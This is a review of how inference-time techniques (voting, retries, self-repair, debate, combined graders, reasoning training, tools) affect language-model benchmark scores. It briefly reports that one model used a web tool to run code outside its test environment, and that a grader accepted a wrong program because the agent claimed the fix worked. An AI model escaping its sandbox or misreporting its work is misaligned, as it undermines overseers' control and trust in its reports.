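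In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) used a plain vote on 100 GSM8K problems. With five samples, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 78% to 90%, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 78% to 74.3%. With 20 samples, GPT-5.2 corrected 18 of its 22 original errors but lost 10 of its 78 correct answers. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected 14 errors but lost 18 correct answers.

These results are weak evidence about the models' reasoning. GPT-4o mini, a much older and weaker model, scored 94% on GSM8K in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, so a score of 78% for either of these models suggests that Mehta's script misread many answers or cut them off. Voting may have fixed some of those failures. A score of 74.3% is also impossible on exactly 100 problems. Of the eight changes in accuracy that Mehta tested, only GPT-5.2's gain with five samples was statistically significant.

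### Simple retries and elaborate coding agents

For code, a test is often available and works better than a vote, because it can show whether the program works. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) used such tests to build very simple baselines for comparison with three published coding agents. The retry method prompts GPT-4 for a program, runs the example tests in the problem statement, and prompts it again if the program fails, up to five attempts in all. The warming method does the same but makes the model's answers more random on later attempts.

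On HumanEval, they compared these methods with LATS, Reflexion and LDB. LDB is an agent that checks a program's execution step by step to find bugs. The table gives the average score over five runs and the total cost of answering all 164 problems with GPT-4.

| Method | Correct | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| LDB | 93.3% | $6.36 |
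| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LATS | 88.0% | $134.50 |

LDB seems to add 3.7 points over a single answer. Warming adds 3.6 points without any debugging and costs less than half as much as LDB, so almost all of LDB's apparent gain on this benchmark could come from having more attempts and a test to check them. LATS scored lower than warming and cost 55 times as much.

Kapoor and colleagues found no papers that had compared a new agent with methods like these on HumanEval. They conclude that nobody had yet shown whether debugging and reflection help with code generation, though they allow that these techniques may be useful on harder problems. GPT-4 already solved nine out of ten HumanEval problems, so there was little room for any technique to improve its score. LATS raised the weaker GPT-3.5 from 73.9% to 80.4%, but without a retry result for that model, we can't tell how much of the gain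 came from extra attempts.

Comparing costs can also improve the choice of techniques. In a second experiment, Kapoor and colleagues searched for few-shot examples and settings that would help a system find the right Wikipedia passages for HotpotQA questions. When they also aimed to keep prompts short, the system's running cost fell by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama 3 70B, at similar accuracy. The savings covered the cost of the search after about 1,300 questions.

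Current agents still differ widely in cost. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that a study called HarnessTax found that the choice of scaffold affects cost far more than success on software problems. The strongest pairing of model and scaffold succeeded in 97.8% of its attempts on one sample of tasks, so a better scaffold could do little there except lower the cost.

On a harder benchmark, higher scores still tend to cost more. *SLR-Eval* (2026) tests 23 agents on designing specifications for real software projects, and finds a correlation of 0.80 between their ranks by score and by cost. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 0.447 out of 1, at its maximum effort setting. At a lower setting, it scored 0.274 for a tenth of the cost. The correlation mixes different models with different amounts of effort, so it can't show how extra spending affects any one model. More effort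 did not help every model. But a ranking by score alone partly reflects how much each agent spent.

### Repairing an answer or starting again

When a program fails, the system can show the model the error message and ask for a correction, or it can discard the program and ask for a new one. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) compared the two with equal numbers of samples, using models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Repair was not always better than fresh samples, especially when the total number of samples was small. Repair worked better when the first attempts were more varied.

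*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) repeated the comparison on HumanEval with newer models. The repair method made up to five attempts, basing each new attempt on the previous program and its error message. The alternative was to generate five independent programs and count the problem as solved if any passed.

| Model | One answer | Repair | Five fresh samples | Tokens for repair | Tokens for fresh samples |
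|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195,000 | 219,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9% | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112,000 | 231,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6% | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155,000 | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8% | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102,000 | 223,000 |

Repair gains 10.4 points over a single answer for Llama 3.3 70B, and fresh samples gain 8.0, so about three quarters of the improvement is available without error messages. The fraction is similar for Llama 4 Scout. For Qwen3 32B, fresh samples gain as much as repair, and for the 8B model they gain more. Arimbur suggests that stronger models make better use of error messages, while a weak model benefits more from varied attempts. The scores fit this explanation, but repair always used the model's least random setting and fresh sampling did not, which also affects the comparison.

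Arimbur finds that repair is always more token-efficient, but the comparison is unfair to fresh sampling. Repair stopped as soon as a program passed, while fresh sampling wrote five programs even if the first was correct. With Llama 3.3 70B, fresh sampling took 820 calls of about 280 tokens each, and repair took 236 calls of about 475. If fresh sampling had also stopped at the first success, it would have needed roughly 250 calls, or 70,000 tokens, compared with about 112,000 for repair. It would still have scored 2.4 points lower.

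Both methods also had access to the tests that determined the final score. In ordinary use, a programmer may have only a few example tests, or none, and either method would then sometimes stop at a wrong program. Kapoor and colleagues withheld the scoring tests from their retry methods and let them see only the example tests.

How often repair worked depended on the type of error. The models repaired about 77% of programs that used an undefined name and 66% of those with invalid syntax, but only 45% of those that ran and gave the wrong result. An undefined name produces an error message that points to the problem, while a wrong result gives little information about the cause. Arimbur suggests that for weaker models it may be best to repair programs with undefined names or invalid syntax and start again on those that give the wrong result, but did not test this combination.

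Repair may also work better with chain of thought. When the prompt told the model to reason about the error before fixing it, two rounds of repair gained 12.2 points for Llama 3.3 70B instead of 6.7. The effect was smaller for the 8B model, which gained 11.6 points instead of 9.8. Some of this could be chance, because the scores of the 70B model's first answers differed by 3 points between these runs, even though the prompts at that stage were the same.

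### Debate

In a multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and then answer again. The system usually takes a majority vote after the last round, so when a debate beats a single answer, the gain may come from the vote.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of voting from that of debate by taking a vote before the debate as well as after it. They used five agents, seven benchmarks, and nine versions of debate that differed in who read whose answers and for how many rounds.

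| Average score | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best version of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |

Voting alone gained 4.9 points for Qwen and 10.4 for Llama. Adding a debate before the vote reduced those gains to 1.7 and 7.9 points, even in the best versions, which is interference. Those versions added two rounds of debate, so they needed 15 answers per question instead of five. The result is more convincing because picking the best of nine versions should have favoured debate.

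Qwen's average loss from debate comes from one benchmark, simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and the best overall version of debate scored 76%. Without that benchmark, Qwen averages 73.2% with voting and 73.4% with debate, while voting still leads by about 2 points for Llama. So debate does not always do harm, but there is little sign that it adds anything to voting.

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, each agent has some belief in every possible answer and adds one unit to an answer each time it sees another agent give it. If the agents start out equally well informed, an agent's confidence in the right answer can rise or fall in any one debate but on average stays the same, which makes it a martingale. An agent that starts with 60% confidence, for example, will on average end with 60%. In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy also stayed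 roughly flat from round to round.

The explanation assumes that agents only count answers and do not judge the arguments for them. If a model can recognise a good argument that it failed to produce itself, debate could still help. Results on a set of medical questions hint at this. Agents with different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, scored 84.2% in the best debate and 82.4% with a vote. But on GSM8K, with a different set of roles, voting did better, scoring 93.7% against 89.0% for the best debate.

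Choi and colleagues also tried to keep agents from abandoning right answers during the debate. When agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority, Qwen's average rose from about 73% to 76%, roughly the level of voting alone. It rose above 82% when agents kept any correct answer, but like the perfect choice of prompts, this requires having the right answer in advance.

### Graders that make different mistakes

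Methods of choosing among answers can also work well together. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, paired two graders in a coding agent.

The system's 32-billion-parameter model attempts each software problem 26 times, and a grader picks one attempt to submit. The problems come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects.

One grader runs tests, including new ones that another model writes for the problem. The other is a model trained to read the agent's work and estimate the chance that it is correct.

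| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 34.4% |
| 26 attempts, test-based grader | 43.7% |
| 26 attempts, model-based grader | 42.8% |
| 26 attempts, both graders | 51.0% |
| At least one of the 26 attempts is correct | 64.4% |

The test-based grader adds 9.3 points to a single attempt, and the model-based grader adds 8.4. The model-based grader still adds 7.3 points when the system already has the tests, so the gains add up almost fully. Adding the gains as points, error shares or log-odds predicts a score between 51% and 53% for the pair. This makes the exponent of 0.9 that Lifland and colleagues gave to majority voting look less extreme, at least for methods that judge answers on different evidence.

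Jain and colleagues examined why the graders make different mistakes. The tests often can't separate correct programs from incorrect ones. On most problems, fewer than 20% of the tests gave different results for the top-ranked correct and incorrect programs. A few tests passed incorrect programs and failed correct ones. The model-based grader gives finer scores, but it relies partly on the agent's commentary. In one case, it accepted an incorrect program after the agent had written that the fix worked. When the grader had no record of the agent's work, its result fell from 42.8% to 37.6%.

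The combined system first uses the model-based grader to discard weak attempts, then ranks the rest by how many tests they pass, breaking ties with the model's score. Skipping the first step lowers the result from 51.0% to 49.8%, probably because misleading tests then have more chances to rank a bad program highly. *SWE-RM* (2025) reports that another project, DeepSWE, also got better results by combining the two kinds of grader.

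Spending money on better grading can help more than spending it on more attempts. Increasing the number of attempts from 16 to 21 raised the combined system's score from 47.6% to 48.4%. Running the test-writing model five more times instead raised it to 49.3%, and those runs usually cost much less than extra attempts.

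## Models trained to reason and use tools

Since late 2024, developers have trained many models to do on their own what users once had to set up. Reasoning models work through a long chain of thought before answering, and newer models also decide when to search the web or run code. Much of this training is reinforcement learning that rewards attempts ending in a correct answer.

If a technique worked by getting the model to do something it now does anyway, adding the technique should improve results little. The behaviour may matter as much as before, but comparing results with and without the prompt no longer measures its effect.

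Most of the evidence comes from comparing released models, which differ in size, data and age as well as in this training. Newer models also make fewer mistakes, so any technique has less to correct. These comparisons can show that a technique helps one model less than another, but they can't prove that this is because training already provided the same benefit.

### Asking a reasoning model to reason

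Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School tested eight models on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025). Each model answered every question 25 times with each of three prompts, which told it to answer directly without explanation, told it to think step by step, or gave no instruction about how to answer. The table compares the first two prompts for six of the models.

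| Model | Trained to reason | Change in average score from asking for steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | +13.5 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | +11.7 points |
| GPT-4o mini | No | +4.4 points |
| o4-mini | Yes | +3.1 points |
| o3-mini | Yes | +2.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | −3.3 points |

The other two ordinary models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, gained between 4.4 and 13.5 points. GPT-4o mini's gain could be due to chance. The three reasoning models gained 0.9 points on average and took 20% to 80% longer, adding about 10 to 20 seconds per request. Step-by-step answers from the ordinary models took 5 to 15 seconds longer than direct ones.

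The gains of the ordinary models depend on the baseline. Many of them reasoned in steps without any instruction. Telling them to answer directly removed that reasoning, and asking for steps restored it. So even models that developers did not present as reasoning models had probably learned some chain-of-thought reasoning in training.

When Gemini 1.5 Pro reasoned in steps, its average score rose, but the number of questions it answered correctly on all 25 attempts fell by 34. Meincke and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps with hard questions but introduces variable errors on easy ones. Voting can remove such errors, so chain of thought and voting should combine well on a model like this.

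Among the reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 26 questions on the same strict measure. On a looser measure, which counts a question as solved if at least 51% of attempts are right, o4-mini gained 11 questions. This threshold is close to a majority vote. But with three models and several thresholds, one gain of this size is weak evidence.

*From Medprompt to o1* (2024) also tested solved examples. Medprompt is a prompting method that combines solved examples, chain of thought and voting. On medical exam questions, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview, without any special prompting, mostly outscored GPT-4 with Medprompt. Adding solved examples lowered o1-preview's scores. Combining several of its answers could still help, but at a high cost. We would expect this if reasoning training supplies the steps but leaves some random error between attempts.

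Results from 2026 are mostly consistent with this. The prompts in *ReasonLab* barely changed the scores of models that already reason, and Claude Haiku 4.5's scores also barely changed when Liu varied its scaffold instructions.

More reasoning still raises scores in current models, but users now control it with an effort setting instead of a phrase in the prompt. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 68.0% at medium effort and 73.4% at maximum effort on CursorBench, a set of coding tasks based on real use of the Cursor editor.

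### What reasoning training adds

Epoch AI's estimate that reasoning training raised scores about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute is based on three math and science benchmarks. For o1 compared with GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, the gain was equivalent to about a ninefold increase. Separate Epoch AI data show that each tenfold increase in training compute adds about 12 points on that benchmark once models are past 10^24 operations, so a ninefold increase would add between 11 and 12 points.

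The gain is much smaller on some other tasks. Epoch AI compared the average scores of reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts on each benchmark in its collection, and found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of them. Reasoning models barely beat ordinary ones at guessing where a photo was taken or at writing fiction. Gains may be larger in math because developers can check answers automatically, which gives them a clear signal to train on. But this would not explain why reasoning models also did better on a test of open-ended creative answers.

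Epoch AI splits the Claude gain roughly evenly between training and longer thinking. It counts everything Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained with extended thinking switched off as a gain from training. But even in that mode, the model wrote two to three times as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its presumed starting point, so some of the gain attributed to training came from longer output.

Toby Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) uses the same data to correct for this. Ord plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote, and the scores rose along a nearly straight line. The line gives an estimate of what the model would score if it wrote only as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The difference between that estimate and the older model's actual score is the improvement at equal length, and the rest of the gain comes from writing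 more.

| Benchmark | Better reasoning at equal length | Longer reasoning | Share from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| OTIS Mock AIME, a practice math competition | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ord concludes that most of the gain requires extra computation for every answer. On the MATH problems, the last 28 points took up to 30 times as much text.

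As with any two techniques, how much of the 34-point gain on MATH is credited to training and how much to length depends on the order in which they are added. Ord adds training first, which gives it only 6 points. The missing fourth score is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing 30 times as much. If the older model couldn't make use of the extra room and gained nothing, training would be worth 6 points at the short length and 34 at the long one, while length would be worth nothing before training and 28 points after it. Averaging over both orders would then give training 20 points and length 14. This reading fits Ord's own explanation that training taught the model to use long chains productively.

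The split may also not generalise, because it comes from one pair of models by one company. Outsiders can only assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If it started from something better, even less of the gain at equal length would be due to reasoning training. The straight line can't hold for scores near 0% or 100%, which matters most for the mock AIME, although Ord reports that length still accounts for the larger share with any S-curve. Ord also suggests a more important comparison, between successive generations of reasoning models.

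Public data on later generations, however, show improvements that didn't depend on longer answers. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 2 points higher on an index of coding tasks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while using a third as many tokens. On a broader index, the two models had the same score, and the newer one again used fewer tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* likewise describes better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. But new releases also differ in their main training run and much else, so these comparisons don't measure what reinforcement learning alone contributed.

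A cleaner comparison uses two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one took nine times as much compute to train. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared them at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The larger model scored higher at every level. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, it gained about five times as much from each extra token as the smaller model. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more per token. Each estimate of the gain per token comes from only three effort levels, but the reversal suggests that more training can make longer reasoning either more or less valuable, depending on the task.

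### Tools in 2026 models

A model trained to use tools still needs the tools. It can learn when to search and what to search for, but the search engine remains outside the model. Training might remove the need for a tool, however, if a newer model already knows the fact or can do the calculation unaided, for example.

Developers often report benchmark results with and without tools. Such results for two models allow a two-by-two comparison, in which the first change is switching to the newer model and the second is adding tools. The next table makes this comparison for two Anthropic models from 2026, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor in November.

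Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions on dozens of subjects. Its scores come from Anthropic's table, as reproduced by the software company Vellum. Chartography has 100 tasks that involve reading specialised charts. In these tasks, the model can use tools to crop the image and analyse it with code.

| | Humanity's Last Exam | Chartography |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, no tools | 56.6% | 29.6% |
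| Opus 5, tools | 63.6% | 83.0% |
| Fable 5.1, no tools | 60.9% | 42.6% |
| Prediction for Fable 5.1 with tools: add points | 67.9% | 96.0% |
| Prediction: remove shares of errors | 67.2% | 86.1% |
| Prediction: add log-odds | 67.6% | 89.6% |
| Fable 5.1, tools (actual) | 65.0% | 86.2% |

On Chartography, tools add 53 points to Opus 5's score and 44 to Fable 5.1's. The smaller gain looks like a ceiling effect rather than a sign that better models benefit less from tools, because tools already take Opus 5 to 83%, which leaves little room for Fable 5.1 to score higher. Adding 53 points to Fable 5.1's score without tools overestimates its score with tools by almost 10 points, while the error-share rule predicts it almost exactly. The log-odds rule overestimates it by 3 points, which could be chance with only 100 tasks.

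The size of the gain matters more here than the interaction. All of these scores were measured at maximum reasoning effort, so even extensive reasoning did not replace the ability to crop and measure the image. Anthropic adds that working on the image with code can be much cheaper than additional reasoning.

On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, Fable 5.1 with tools scored 65.0%, while all three rules predict more than 67%. The 100% limit on scores doesn't explain the shortfall, because two of the rules already account for it. The interaction is −2.9 points, with a standard error of up to 2 points, so the results from these two models alone are not enough to tell whether the gains overlap at all.

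Other models also gained less from tools the higher they scored without them. In a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from developers' documents, tools raised GPT-5.5's score of 41.4% by 10.8 points and Claude Opus 4.8's score of 49.8% by 8.1 points. Opus 5 gained 7.0 points and Fable 5.1 gained 4.1.

The newer models may already know more of the facts that a search would find, or the scores with tools may be approaching a ceiling caused by wrong official answers or questions that no available tool helps with. Five Anthropic models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, scored between 63.6% and 65.0% with tools, although their scores without tools ranged from 56.6% to 60.9%. A ceiling of about 67% would make the log-odds prediction for Fable 5.1 match its actual score, while a ceiling of 80% would remove only about a quarter of the shortfall. If any system scored well above 67% on the same questions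 without cheating, overlap between what the models know and what search finds would become the better explanation.

The rules for tool use could also affect the measured gain from tools. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam and marked an answer wrong if the model had found it on such a site. It also gave Fable 5.1 a restricted tool for opening web pages, after another model had used an unrestricted one to run code outside its test environment. Any earlier model that Anthropic tested under looser rules would appear to gain more from tools.

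A small gain near the top of a benchmark can also hide a large reduction in errors. On 49 research-level math problems, attempted four times each, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 91.33% without tools (179 of 196 attempts) and 93.88% with them (184 of 196). Tools cut its errors from 17 to 12, or by 29%, compared with about 10% for Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam. A difference of five attempts could easily be luck, but the 2.6-point gain is no evidence that the model has stopped benefiting from tools.

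In 2026, Zhou and colleagues made the most recent full comparison of tools with extra reasoning, using GPT-6 Luna. More reasoning raised the model's score by almost three times as many points with tools as without. Tools and extra reasoning therefore complemented each other even in a model that already reasons and uses tools well.

Using several agents also still helps some recent models. On BrowseComp, whose questions require persistent web searching, it raised Opus 4.8's score from 84.3% to 88.5% and that of the stronger Mythos 5 from 88.0% to 93.3%. The three rules predict between 91% and 92% for Mythos 5 with several agents, so these results show no sign that a better model makes the extra agents redundant. The point or two above the prediction could be chance.

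Using a team of agents may improve speed more than quality. Anthropic had Fable 5.1 rebuild 166 programs from their compiled files and documentation. A team of five agents reached an average score of 0.6 in half the time a single agent took. A lead agent that could start helpers at will was slower than the team but finished with the highest score. Both arrangements produced results sooner than a single agent but used more tokens.

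Scaffolds can matter even more. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, at maximum reasoning effort with the benchmark foundation's standard scaffold. The site also reports a score of 99.9% with a different setup, which the foundation calls a provider adapter. A developer who had tested only the standard scaffold would have underestimated the model by 37 points.

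When a model scores 99.9%, the benchmark can't show whether another technique would help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level math problems, and 100% on a test of exploiting software flaws. To find out how techniques combine in models this strong, researchers need harder tasks or another measure, such as cost.

### A limit set by pre-training compute

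If gains from training after the main run kept adding up, people could keep improving an old model indefinitely. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, looked for a limit in the scores of several thousand open models. Many of these are versions of the same base models, fine-tuned by different people. Versions of one base model share the compute used in its main training run, or pre-training, so the best of them show how much later training has achieved with that compute.

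For each of six benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues estimated the score that only 2% of models exceed at a given amount of pre-training compute. They used the 98th percentile instead of the top score because a few outliers would distort the top. The fitted limit is an S-curve:

limit = y₀ + L × σ(a + βz)

Here z is the logarithm of pre-training compute, and σ is the standard S-curve from 0 to 1. The floor is y₀ and the ceiling is y₀ + L. Because β can't be negative, more compute never lowers the limit.

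They then fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next, between mid-2024 and March 2025. The share of newer models below the old limit stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98% on GPQA, the knowledge exam MMLU-Pro, and two sets of reasoning problems, BBH and MuSR. More of the newer models exceeded the limit than expected from the curve on the hardest MATH problems and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions exactly.

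The stability is less impressive because even a flat limit, which ignored compute, had an average error of only 3.6 points across all six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve. The periods were also just a few months long. A better test came from 2,400 additional models released up to March 2026. The old limits still held for most of the benchmarks, and MATH was again the main exception.

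The benchmarks also differ in how much there was to gain. Base models, which have had no later training, were already close to the limit on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH and IFEval. Fine-tuning can teach a model to work through a problem or follow a format, but it seldom adds much knowledge.

In a second analysis, by model size and date, the MATH limit for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, the limit rose only from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept their lead. These figures hold size constant but not compute, since developers have trained newer small models on much more text. When Zhang and colleagues compared models by compute, the MATH limit rose mainly for the models with the most compute. The newer training methods therefore seem to have added more to strong base models than to weak ones, so no single number would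 describe their gain.

The study doesn't establish a maximum for the total improvement from all techniques, because its tests left out most of them. Every model went through the same fixed evaluation, without tools, scaffolds or voting. On the four benchmarks where the limit held, the evaluation checks which listed option the model rates most likely, so the model can't write out any reasoning first. On MATH and IFEval, where the limit moved, the model writes an answer. That difference alone might explain much of the movement.

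The GPQA results suggest how much this matters. The fitted limit is 42% at 10^24 operations of pre-training compute. But in Ruiloba Portilla's data, the best models with about that much training compute reached 70% on GPQA Diamond when they could write 1.6 million tokens, about 14 times as many as models with ten times the training compute needed. The two analyses use different versions of the benchmark and group models differently, but the 28-point gap is too large to dismiss.

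Longer reasoning has limits too. In every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given length. The useful length has grown over time on most of the benchmarks, however, and scores at a given length have risen. Zhang and colleagues expect the limits they found to rise too, and a new kind of training could raise them without more pre-training compute.
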